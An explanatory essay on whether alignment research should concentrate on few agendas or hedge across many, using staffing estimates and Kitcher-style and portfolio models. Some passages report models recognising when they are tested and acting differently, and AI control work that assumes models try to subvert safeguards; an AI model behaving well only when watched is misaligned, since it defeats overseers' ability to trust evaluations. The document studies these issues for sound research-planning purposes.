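# Committing or hedging in alignment research when results come late

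## What it means to commit or hedge before the results are in

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what their developers and users intend. The field is small, with estimates ranging from a few hundred people to a little over a thousand, spread across dozens of lines of research. For most of these lines, nobody will know for years whether the work succeeded. The field therefore has to decide where its people go before it has the results that would make the decision easy. It can put most of them behind a few approaches and keep them there, or it can spread them over many approaches, with fewer people on each.

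### Agendas, verdicts and pivots

An agenda is a line of research with its own methods, assumptions and account of how it would help. The assumptions are easy to overlook. Iterative alignment, the standard practice at AI companies, means training a model further on feedback about its outputs until it behaves as its developers want. Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, listed the assumptions this approach depends on, including that progress is fairly smooth, that models cannot easily deceive people at the first attempt, and that alignment is easier to achieve than the relevant capabilities. People who work on AI control assume much less. They suppose that the model is already trying to subvert its safeguards, and they look for procedures that get useful work out of it anyway. If advanced models can easily deceive people, iterative alignment rests on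 a false assumption, and the control researchers are the ones who prepared for that case.

A verdict is evidence strong enough to settle whether an agenda has succeeded or failed. The payoff lag is the time between putting effort into an agenda and learning whether it worked. Committing means putting most of the available effort into one or a few agendas and keeping it there until the verdict. Hedging means dividing effort among agendas so that if one fails, the whole effort doesn't fail with it. Pivoting means moving effort from one agenda to another before a verdict.

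Commitment in this sense takes both concentration and persistence. An organisation that puts everybody on one agenda but moves them all to a new one every year has concentrated its effort without committing to any agenda.

A research programme can change direction without having failed. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, allocated £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to *A layman friendly summary of alignment research*, a 2026 note for the French administration. The programme first aimed to build a prototype "gatekeeper", an AI that would verify mathematically that another AI's actions were harmless before letting it act. ARIA dropped the prototype in November 2025, although nobody had shown that a gatekeeper could not work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributed the change to the speed of frontier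 AI progress and said the agency still believed in the programme's vision. The programme turned to general verification tools that AI companies could use themselves, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, revised after the change, moved £18 million away from fine-tuning machine-learning models.

### Why the verdicts come late

Alignment research is partly for systems more capable than any that exist yet, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from current ones. The disagreement became public in June 2026, when Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, pointed out that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One commenter reconstructed the case for treating this as a separate problem. The argument is that what works on current systems reveals little about superintelligent ones, and that people whose goal is a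 well-behaved current model will drift towards methods that depend on the model being weak, because those methods get results easily.

Another commenter, who also rates the more theoretical work highly, thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help. They expected several current lines of work to stay important as systems grow more powerful, including scalable supervision (ways for people to oversee work they could not do themselves), the science of how training generalises, and attempts to read a network's internal workings. But they granted "a real chance" that such methods will break down if AI progress becomes explosive.

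How long researchers must wait for results depends on which view is right. If lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next, each new model provides some of the evidence. If they don't, the evidence that matters arrives only with the system whose safety is in question. The wait also depends on which systems researchers target. Another commenter on *PSA* distinguished methods that should work at any level of capability from methods that only need to work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. Researchers who target the earliest systems should get their answer sooner.

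Measurements on existing models look fairly encouraging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become better aligned as they become more capable, on several measures including compliance with their written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. These results partly support iterative alignment, but only if good behaviour under test carries over to real use. The note for the French administration gives grounds for doubting this, because the alignment companies achieve now may be "superficial" and erode when an outsider or the model itself works against it, or under strong enough training pressure. This is the note's own position, and it acknowledges that other researchers expect existing methods to generalise step by step.

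Evidence also goes out of date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change. This is roughly what one would expect if findings about one generation of models become outdated before many people have had time to check them.

### Three kinds of lateness

Some results take years to produce. CORAL, a small American organisation, pursues the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to develop new mathematics for controlling which values an AI acquires during training. According to the French note, it has a budget of $100,000 a year and two or three full-time staff. The researchers report steady progress and are optimistic, but they are very uncertain about how long the programme will take. More people and money could plausibly shorten such a wait, which favours concentrating effort, although adding people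 does not always speed up mathematics.

Other results are already in, but nobody can judge them. In deliberative alignment, developers retrain a model to cite principles such as "No secret actions or strategic deception" and to act on them. The French note reports success rates of 97 to 99.6 per cent on current models. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this training makes them better at it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol from late in its training failed to follow instructions 87 per cent of the time when they had information that the evaluator rewards task completion, and 9 per cent when they had information that it rewards honesty. Apollo also declined to issue an official evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, saying that the model's awareness of testing made the results unreliable.

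Under such conditions, a high score is equally consistent with an aligned model and with one that behaves well only when it is being watched. Adding staff to deliberative alignment would do little to distinguish the two. Better tests would help, and they may well come from another agenda, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Hedging therefore insures against failure and can also help researchers learn sooner whether an agenda works, because work on one agenda can improve the tests of another.

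A result can also be known to be sound before it is of any use for alignment. ARIA's verification tools, for example, prove that a piece of software meets its specification, and engineers can check today whether they do that properly. But the tools won't contribute to AI safety until developers build on them; ARIA wants them to become "a foundational component for the next generation of AI". The main danger here is that AI develops in a direction where the tools don't fit, or that they arrive too late to help.

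### Who is choosing

An individual researcher can hardly hedge. Expertise takes years to build, and someone who gives one day a week to each of five agendas probably won't get far on any of them.

Organisations have more room to choose between committing and hedging, and they choose differently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), with six to ten researchers, works on a single bet by its founder, Paul Christiano. It plans to turn the informal notion of an "explanation" of a neural network's behaviour into mathematics, use it to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The French note gives no completion date and cites Christiano's estimate that the work currently cuts risk by less than about 1 per cent. Resolution, an American organisation founded in 2026 with $160 million, plans to have 40 to 80 staff and pursues many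 different agendas at once. Both approaches can be sensible. ARC's bet is a long shot, but it is reasonable as a small part of the field's work, though it would be strange for everyone to pursue it.

A funder can hedge by supporting several organisations that have each committed to one approach, so that their researchers don't have to divide their attention. A funder can also unintentionally narrow the range of work in a field, because one decision about a large programme moves many people at once. The French note estimates that 50 mathematicians and software engineers worked full-time on Safeguarded AI, and ARIA's change of mind affected the whole programme.

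The best choice for an individual researcher can be worse for the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agenda has a 30 per cent chance of success and another has 20 per cent, that the two chances are independent, and that either success would be enough. A researcher who wants to be part of a success picks the first. If everybody does the same, the field's chance is also 30 per cent. If some people go to each agenda, and neither agenda suffers from having fewer of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The split helps the field, even though each person who joins the weaker agenda has a 20 per cent chance of being part of a success instead of 30.

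Suppose instead that splitting the staff halves each agenda's chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.235, which is worse than 30 per cent, so everybody should have stayed on one agenda. Whether to split therefore depends on how much an agenda loses when half its people leave. It also depends on whether the agendas fail independently, because two that would fail for the same reason offer much less protection than two independent ones.

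### Where the people are now

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* for 2025 sorts about 800 links to papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025 into roughly 70 agendas. The reviewers call it shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. In their *Methodology*, they acknowledge that an agenda is a loose unit, which may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Their examples range from Anthropic's very coherent work on circuits inside networks to the "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious" practice of iterative alignment. A different team could have sorted the same papers into 40 agendas or 100.

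The staffing estimates are rough, but the differences between agendas are far larger than any plausible error:

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Train models further on feedback about their outputs | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained network | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's activity into features people can interpret | 50–100 |
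| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply partial insight into networks to concrete safety problems | 30–60 |
| AI control | Get useful work from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how systems form concepts | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study how the brain produces social and moral instincts | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

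The field looks thoroughly hedged if you count agendas, but its people are heavily concentrated on one of them, iterative alignment. Part of the reason is commercial, since most of the industry pays for this work in the course of making its products. The concentration is also partly a deliberate bet. The commenter who defended incremental work in the discussion of *PSA* saw much more investment in incremental improvements than in methods that scale indefinitely, and attributed this partly to a growing interest in aligning slightly superhuman systems first and "building the plane as we fly it".

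Agendas differ in the kind of evidence they can collect before their final results are in. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes researchers who get feedback from proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that nobody can test yet. The mathematical agendas at the bottom of the table have little feedback of this kind.

A field can also spread its work over many agendas and still have few people on a problem that could make them all fail. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 that address corrigibility, the property of a system that does not resist correction or shutdown.

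The size of the field depends on who is counted. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised an estimate for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours from 300 to 400. A 2025 count of the field's organisations found about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The French note is more recent but also describes 2025. Its figure of 1,250 safety researchers worldwide adds 100 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 at Safeguarded AI to the earlier total. That total already included some of the institute's staff, so the new figure may count a few dozen people twice. It also includes many people who do policy work rather than research. Arb Research's reviewers put the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year.

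The figures are much smaller for alignment in a narrower sense. The commenter who defended incremental work guessed in June 2026 that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment research. Nguyen and peterbarnett, who were thinking of superintelligence, could name little more than ARC, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals.

These totals do not agree. The 2025 count lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, whereas the shallow review counts more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, most of them in the companies' post-training teams. Whether the field has hedged or committed therefore depends a good deal on whether those teams count as part of it. Counts by organisation also omit researchers at universities and companies that do not call their work AI safety, and include employees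 of safety organisations who do other work.

Headcounts also don't show how much money each group has. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that wants to build an AI that can predict but not act, has raised $30 million for about 15 researchers. ARC has $500,000 a year for six to ten.

Arb Research's reviewers used only public information, and they admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. An agenda that needs ten years of groundwork may publish almost nothing for the first five, and a survey like this will then record it as tiny or miss it. This omission matters most for research with long payoff lags, and it is harder to fix than the survey's other omissions.

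## Diminishing returns and critical mass

In the earlier example of two agendas, halving an agenda's staff either left its chance of success unchanged or halved it. Most real agendas presumably fall between these two cases, and a few may fall outside them. Philosophers of science describe this relation with a return function, which gives the probability that an agenda succeeds for each number of people working on it.

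### Dividing N workers between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used return functions to work out how someone with complete control of the scientific workforce should assign it. His example is a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist better odds, so every chemist chooses it, and they "are still working on the problem." Each chose sensibly, but nobody tried building models, which would have worked.

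Suppose the ruler has N workers, puts n of them on method 1 and leaves N − n for method 2. Write p₁(n) for the probability that method 1 delivers the answer with n workers, and p₂(N − n) for the probability that method 2 does so with the rest. The ruler wants to make this sum as large as possible:

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − the probability that both deliver

Kitcher set the last term to zero, which means that at most one of the methods can work. He then tried two shapes for the return function. The first has diminishing returns from the start:

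p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

The p without brackets is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited staff. The number e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly adding workers brings the method closer to its ceiling. At k = 0.05, the first 14 workers bring a method halfway to its ceiling, and the next 14 close half of the remaining gap. At k = 0.01, getting halfway takes 69 workers.

At the best split, the last worker on each method adds the same amount, so nobody could do more good by moving. Setting the two marginal gains equal and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

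n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The ruler should divide the workforce whenever this n is smaller than N, that is, when ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. A large workforce, a quick response to effort and similar ceilings all favour splitting.

In an example with illustrative numbers that are not Kitcher's, the ruler has 100 workers, a favourite with a ceiling of 60 per cent and a rival with a ceiling of 20 per cent. The logarithms of the ceilings differ by about 1.1. At k = 0.05, kN is 5, which is above 1.1, so the ruler should put about 61 workers on the favourite and 39 on the rival. The chance of success is then about 74 per cent, against 60 per cent if everybody backs the favourite. At k = 0.01, kN is 1, which is below 1.1, so all 100 should back the favourite.

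The formula also implies that the favourite's lead over the rival is a fixed number of people, (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k, however large the field is. At k = 0.05 the lead is 22 people. At k = 0.01 it is 110, which is more than the whole workforce, so the rival gets nobody until the field grows past 110. After that, the ruler should split further recruits equally between the two methods. A growing field should therefore hedge more, even if it learns nothing new about its agendas.

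### Agendas that need a critical mass

Kitcher thought that the first shape might not be realistic. A method may gain little from its first few workers, improve rapidly once enough of them have gathered, and level off as it becomes saturated. He described this with an S-shaped function:

p(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² when n is below kN, and p(n) = p from there on

A large k means that a method responds quickly in the first function but slowly in the second, where k is the share of the whole workforce needed to saturate a method.

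With the same 100 workers and two ceilings, the best split depends on how many workers each method needs to reach its ceiling. If each needs 50, an even split reaches both ceilings and gives an 80 per cent chance, against 60 per cent for concentrating on the favourite. If each needs 100, half the staff achieves only half of each ceiling, so an even split gives 40 per cent and concentrating still gives 60. If each needs 80, an even split gives 55 per cent, which is worse than concentrating, but a split of 74 to 26 gives 64 per cent, because the favourite is so close to its ceiling with 74 workers that the other 26 would add almost nothing to it.

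An S-shaped curve also makes it hard to move from concentrating on one method to splitting workers between two. Suppose everyone is on the favourite and 50 workers would saturate either method, so that half the staff are superfluous. The first person to leave raises the rival's chance of success by only about 0.02 percentage points. Ten people who leave together raise it by 2 points, and 50 raise it by the full 20. Anyone who judged the rival by what its first two or three workers achieved would think it hopeless. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads can solve this problem by taking their groups with them. A funder can do the same on a larger scale, as ARIA did with Safeguarded AI.

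### If both methods could work

Kitcher ruled out a double success only to simplify the algebra, and said that the conclusions would be qualitatively similar without that assumption. The numbers change considerably, though. Two alignment agendas can often both be sound, and a second success is worth little to a field that already has one. The table compares Kitcher's assumption with the case where the two methods succeed or fail independently. (Agendas that tend to fail together are a further complication.)

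| Return function | Everyone on the favourite | Split | Chance if only one can work | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing, k = 0.05 | 60% | 61 to 39 | 74% | 65% |
| Diminishing, k = 0.01 | 38% | 61 to 39 | 34% | 32% |
| S-shaped, 50 workers saturate | 60% | 50 to 50 | 80% | 68% |
| S-shaped, 80 workers saturate | 60% | 74 to 26 | 64% | 61% |
| S-shaped, 100 workers saturate | 60% | 50 to 50 | 40% | 37% |

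Under independence, splitting is still better in the cases where it was better before, but by much less. At k = 0.01, it now makes sense to assign a first worker to the rival only when the field reaches about 180 people, instead of 110.

The change also affects what a field should do when it does not know its return functions. Suppose it cannot tell whether k is 0.05 or 0.01. If only one method can work, the field loses about 4 percentage points by splitting when it should concentrate, and more than three times as much by concentrating when it should split, so it should lean towards splitting. If the methods are independent, the two losses are about equal. With S-shaped returns and independent methods, a field that is unsure whether saturation takes 50 or 100 workers loses 23 points by splitting wrongly and 8 by concentrating wrongly. Uncertainty about returns is therefore not in itself a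 reason to hedge.

### What the ruler has to know

Kitcher defended the use of known probabilities as an ordinary idealisation, in which the model puts numbers in place of scientists' rough sense that a method has too many people or has not reached critical mass. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, replied that scientists can agree on which project is more likely to succeed and still assume quite different return functions. The objection is serious because the ranking alone does not determine the allocation. In the example above, the favourite is the same at both values of k, but the rival gets 39 people in one case and none in the other.

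Muldoon and Weisberg also doubted that the probabilities are facts about the projects. A novel project runs only once, so its chance of success cannot be a frequency. Its assumptions are either sound or faulty. For example, chemists who relied on phlogiston, a substance once thought to be released in burning, never had any chance of finding the principles of chemical reactions. Muldoon and Weisberg concluded that a return function is best understood as a set of bets, so two well-informed funders can disagree about a split without either having made a mistake.

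To test how much scientists in the model need to know about each other's choices, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same ceiling, one of which needed more people to reach it. Each scientist went where they expected to add most. When they could all see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves correctly between the projects. Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced how far each scientist could see. At half the full range, a majority chose the easier project, a severe misallocation, and below about 30 per cent nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who saw only a few colleagues on the easier project overestimated how much they would add to it.

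In another set of runs, the scientists could see everyone but had different beliefs about how easy the projects were, though these beliefs were correct on average. Between 1 and 12 per cent of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project, always the easier one. With only 50 scientists, about 17 per cent ended up on the wrong project, but this time it was the harder one. Many alignment agendas have fewer than 50 people, so it would be rash to assume that researchers left to themselves will crowd into the easy work.

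A funder who assigns people centrally avoids some of this, since researchers don't need to know where everyone else is working. But the funder still needs to know the return functions and roughly how many people work on each agenda. Arb Research's estimate for AI control ranges from 5 to 50 people, and if returns follow an S-shaped curve, a funder would need to treat an agenda with 5 people very differently from one with 50.

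Two more of Kitcher's assumptions are hard to apply when results come late. He assumed that once a method delivers an answer, people can recognise whether it is correct. Researchers can't do this from high scores on deliberative alignment, for example. He also assumed that the methods' relative chances of success are the same over any period of time. If one agenda could succeed in 3 years and another in 15, the best split of effort between them depends on when the field needs the answer.

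Kitcher came closer to the problem of late verdicts in a second model, about two rival theories of which exactly one is true. Their probabilities are q₁ and q₂, with q₁ the larger. At a "time of reckoning", the community has gained u₁ if everyone pursued the true theory and lost u₁ if everyone pursued the false one. If it divided, it has gained a smaller amount, u₂, provided that one theory overcame its problems and the other did not, and nothing if the question is still open. When there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better if

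p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

where p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems by then. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and u₂ half as large as u₁, p has to exceed 0.4. In this model, splitting pays because it settles the dispute. A long payoff lag makes a settlement by any given date less likely, which lowers p and weakens the case for splitting.

### Returns that keep rising, and people who cannot move

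Both of Kitcher's curves eventually flatten. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argued that competition between whole research programmes works differently. Each programme has a standard, a shared set of problems, methods and criteria for a good solution. Newcomers have to learn its techniques and get to know its community. Once someone produces a result, everyone else in the programme can use it with almost no effort. Each new member therefore makes the programme more attractive to the next. On their account, Kitcher's model describes the special case where everyone already shares one standard.

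In their simulations, 1,000 scientists repeatedly chose among five programmes. A programme's appeal to each scientist was that scientist's liking for it, between 0 and 1, plus c times the programme's share of recent output. At c = 0, the programmes stayed about equal in size. At c = 1 or more, everyone ended up in one programme and stayed there. At c = 0.75, with new scientists replacing older ones who died, a programme grew to more than 40 per cent of the field and later lost its lead.

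If alignment agendas have returns like these, concentration is more productive than Kitcher's curves suggest, because the 200th researcher still makes the other 199 more useful. But the simulation leaves out how good the programmes are, and small accidents at the start decide which one wins. The many people in iterative alignment may benefit greatly from each other's tools and results even if they have gathered around the wrong approach.

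Kitcher's model also assumes that workers can switch methods without effort. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, called this the "Painless Transferability Assumption" and thought it largely untenable. Taking up a different theory may require little effort, but a new kind of empirical work usually takes weeks or months of training, and some scientists may never convert. Kitcher did mention retraining as an obstacle, but only for moves between fields. Viola concluded that a community that wants variety should create it through doctoral programmes and hiring, since moving trained people later means training them twice. Hiring also has lasting effects, because people trained in one method tend to choose successors who share it.

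In a field where results come late, somebody has to decide years before the evidence comes in how to split researchers between agendas. A small early group on a second agenda is also more valuable than its headcount suggests, because its members can train others if the first agenda fails. Kitcher's formula leaves out this benefit and counts only the group's own chance of success.

### Searching without a map

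Other models do not assume that return functions are known. Weisberg and Muldoon's (2009) *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* represents a research topic as a 101-by-101 grid. Each square is one approach to the topic, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. The simulated scientists start on the flat part and know only what they or their neighbours have visited. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to move uphill. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already explored, and "mavericks" avoid them.

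The mavericks seemed to do far better than the rest. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs, whereas ten followers never did. Four hundred followers covered only 17 per cent of the significant squares, and adding ten mavericks raised the total to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon attributed part of this gain to the followers, whom the mavericks had apparently led out of unproductive areas. They also assumed that mavericks need more resources, and so suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, made each maverick move use ten times the resources of a follower move. All-maverick communities still did best unless resources were very tight.

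Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the original code for two of the three strategies. The followers' rule used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", so a follower on flat ground stepped back and forth between two squares indefinitely. The controls stood still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground. With the followers' rule corrected, ten followers found both peaks in 79 per cent of runs and ten mavericks in 75 per cent. Mavericks also no longer stimulated the followers to explore more. A hundred followers covered 23 per cent of the significant squares on their own and 21 per cent alongside 50 mavericks, so the whole gain in coverage came from the mavericks' own exploration.

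Alexander and colleagues then showed that a population whose members all follow the same rule can search very well. Their "swarm" scientists followed a rule that kept them from crowding each other, and a hundred of them covered more than 80 per cent of the significant squares in 200 steps. On more rugged landscapes, where the value of one choice depends unpredictably on many others, copying successful colleagues made no overall difference. They accepted that variety may help a community learn, but concluded that this model had failed to show it and that whether variety helps depends on the shape of a landscape nobody can see in advance.

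Later work has not settled the question. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a landscape model in which dividing scientists into explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found benefits only when the problems were difficult enough. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could alter those results substantially.

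For alignment research, the larger problem with Weisberg and Muldoon's model is that a scientist who visits a square learns its true significance at once and without effort. An alignment researcher may spend ten years on a square and still not know its significance. Alexander and colleagues pointed out that measurement errors could put mavericks at a disadvantage, because they would avoid a highly significant square that an earlier visitor had wrongly reported as insignificant. Alignment researchers could likewise stay away from a valuable agenda that the field abandoned after a misleading early result.

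### Theory agendas and compute-heavy agendas

Choosing a curve for an alignment agenda is a matter of judgement, and different agendas may well have different curves. A small theory agenda probably has diminishing returns that set in early. One good mathematician can start with very little equipment, and much of the work has to happen in sequence, so the tenth person is likely to add much less than the second. Even organisations as small as CORAL and ARC may already be large enough to work productively. Newcomers do have to learn unfamiliar mathematics first, which could make the returns look S-shaped for a year or two. Extra people can even do harm, a possibility that Kitcher credits the philosopher Stephen Stich with pointing out and that neither of Kitcher's functions allows for.

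An agenda that must train or retrain very large models looks more like the S-shaped curve. It needs engineers, computing power and access to the models before it can run its first informative experiment. Viola makes a similar point about big science, where researchers can often do little or nothing without adequate funding. For such an agenda, n should measure money or computing power instead of people, because 20 researchers without chips may achieve almost nothing. If experiments on small models carry over to large ones, the early part of the curve is steeper and a modest team can achieve something.

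The difference affects how large a hedge should be. Suppose the favourite is a compute-heavy agenda with a ceiling of 60 per cent that needs all 100 of the field's workers (or the money that would employ them) to saturate. The alternative is an independent theory agenda with a ceiling of 20 per cent and a quick response, k = 0.2. Moving ten workers to theory raises the field's overall chance from 60 to about 66 per cent. It lowers the favourite's chance by less than 2 points because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top. If the theory agenda's ceiling were only 2 per cent, moving ten workers would be a mistake, but moving three would still help very slightly.

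The same ten workers would be wasted on a second compute-heavy agenda that needs 80 to saturate it. If that agenda has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, ten workers would give it less than 1 per cent, and the favourite would still lose its 2 points. A field can therefore keep several theory agendas going with a handful of people each, but it has to fund a second compute-heavy agenda at close to full scale or not at all.

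## What portfolio theory does and does not carry over

People who want a research field to hedge often call for a "portfolio" of approaches. The term comes from finance, where Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, used a precise argument about risk to work out when an investor does better to hold several securities than one. Some of his reasoning applies directly to research agendas, but some does not, and his dislike of variance can be the wrong attitude for research.

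### Markowitz's result

Markowitz rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return alone. Anyone who follows it puts all their money into the security with the highest expected return and never has a reason to diversify. Because diversifying is sensible, he added that investors also dislike variance, the average squared difference between actual and expected returns.

Suppose an investor puts a share X₁ of their money into one security and X₂ into another. The expected return of the mixture is just the weighted average of the two. Its variance is

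V = X₁²σ₁² + X₂²σ₂² + 2X₁X₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two returns (the square roots of their variances), and ρ is the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1. If both securities have a standard deviation of 20 per cent and the investor holds equal amounts, the mixture's standard deviation is 20 per cent at ρ = 1, about 17 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and about 14 per cent at ρ = 0. If the two expected returns are equal, this reduction does not lower the investor's expected return.

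Adding securities reduces risk much less if they all tend to move together. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty different railway securities, which is poorly diversified because railway companies tend to do badly at the same time. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit the "law of the average covariance". In the example above, if every pair of securities has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation never falls below 14 per cent however many the investor buys, and two uncorrelated securities are enough to reach that level.

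### What is different about research

An investor can estimate these quantities from past prices. Markowitz suggested starting with the observed figures for some earlier period and letting experienced people adjust them. Hardly any alignment agendas have been shown to succeed or fail, so nobody can count how often two of them have failed together. A funder has to infer the correlation from what the agendas assume.

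Effort also changes an agenda's chance of success, which is why Kitcher needed return functions. Markowitz's argument against maximising expected return assumes, as he says in a footnote, that returns don't depend on what the particular investor holds. That is reasonable for someone buying a few shares, but not for a funder who moves 20 people out of an agenda. Work on one agenda can even set another back. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that an intervention can promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another, partly because researchers fear different threats. For example, making a model more obedient to its developer should help if the danger is an AI with aims of its own, but could make things worse if the danger is the developer.

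The biggest difference is that research results often don't add up the way an investor's returns do. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that when several teams work on the same problem, society often benefits only from the best result, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing. The payoff from two projects is then the larger of the two results, and spreading effort can raise the expected payoff, so even a field that doesn't mind risk can have a reason to hedge.

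Variance also becomes useful when a field can run several projects and keep the best result. Dasgupta and Maskin compared a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5 with one whose range is 3 to 6. Both average 4.5, so Markowitz's investor would choose the narrower range. But the better of two independent projects averages about 4.7 with the narrow range and 5 with the wide one.

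### One success, many successes or every part

How much a field gains from hedging depends on how the results of its agendas combine. For two agendas that each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the table compares the case where they always succeed or fail together with the case where they are independent.

| How results combine | Measure | Together | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Chance of at least one success | 30% | 51% |
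| Successes add up | Expected number of successes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All parts are needed | Chance that both succeed | 30% | 9% |

If one success is enough, as it was for the Manhattan Project's rival ways of making bomb material, hedging means backing agendas that would fail for different reasons. Two agendas of which at most one can work, as in Kitcher's model, are even better than two independent ones, because their chances of success add up, here to 60 per cent.

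If successes add up, the correlation between agendas makes no difference to the expected total. Successes would add up if one agenda reduced the danger from deceptive models, another reduced the danger from misuse, and each was valuable without the other. Hedging then only makes the result steadier, as it does for an investor. A field that cares only about the expected total has no reason to spread people across agendas except diminishing returns.

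Dividing people between the parts of an effort is not a hedge if every part is needed, because the whole effort fails if one part does. Resolution, the new organisation with many agendas, gives the example of AI debate in its launch announcement. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Theorists may show that the systems would behave safely once they had settled into stable strategies, but this is useless if practical training never gets them there. So debate needs both a sound theory of the game and a sound theory of learning.

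When a plan works only if every part succeeds, hedging means making a second attempt at each part. Suppose a plan has three parts, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, so the whole plan has a 12.5 per cent chance. Three extra independent attempts at one part would raise this to 23 per cent, whereas one extra independent attempt at each part would raise it to 42 per cent.

Researchers won't always agree on which of these situations they are in. Resolution expresses the hope that a partial success in one area can fill a gap left by a partial success in another, which falls between the case where results add up and the case where every part is needed. Two funders could accept the same probabilities for every agenda and still disagree about hedging, because they expect the results to combine differently.

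### Five agendas that share an assumption

Suppose one success is enough, and the field has five agendas, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 41 per cent.

Now suppose all five assume that methods which work on current models will also work on far more capable ones, and that this is 50 per cent likely to be true. If it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 10 per cent chance overall, so each must have a 20 per cent chance if the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is

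0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.34

If the assumption is only 20 per cent likely, each agenda must have a 50 per cent chance when it holds, and the result is

0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.19

In this last case, the five agendas together have about the same total chance of success as two independent ones. Adding more agendas on the same assumption can't raise the total above 20 per cent, and a sixth would add only 0.3 percentage points. A sixth agenda on a separate assumption, with the same 10 per cent chance, would add 8 points. Even with a chance of half a per cent, it would add more than 0.3. If the field kept to five agendas but rested three on one assumption and two on another, each assumption independently 20 per cent likely, the total would rise from 19 to 30 per cent.

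Varying the assumptions therefore matters more than adding agendas, provided that the shared assumption is doubtful. If that assumption is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that at least one of the five agendas succeeds is 40 per cent, almost as high as if they were independent.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses of this kind in existing alignment techniques. They were interested in defence in depth, where developers use several techniques at once and a disaster requires all of them to fail. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

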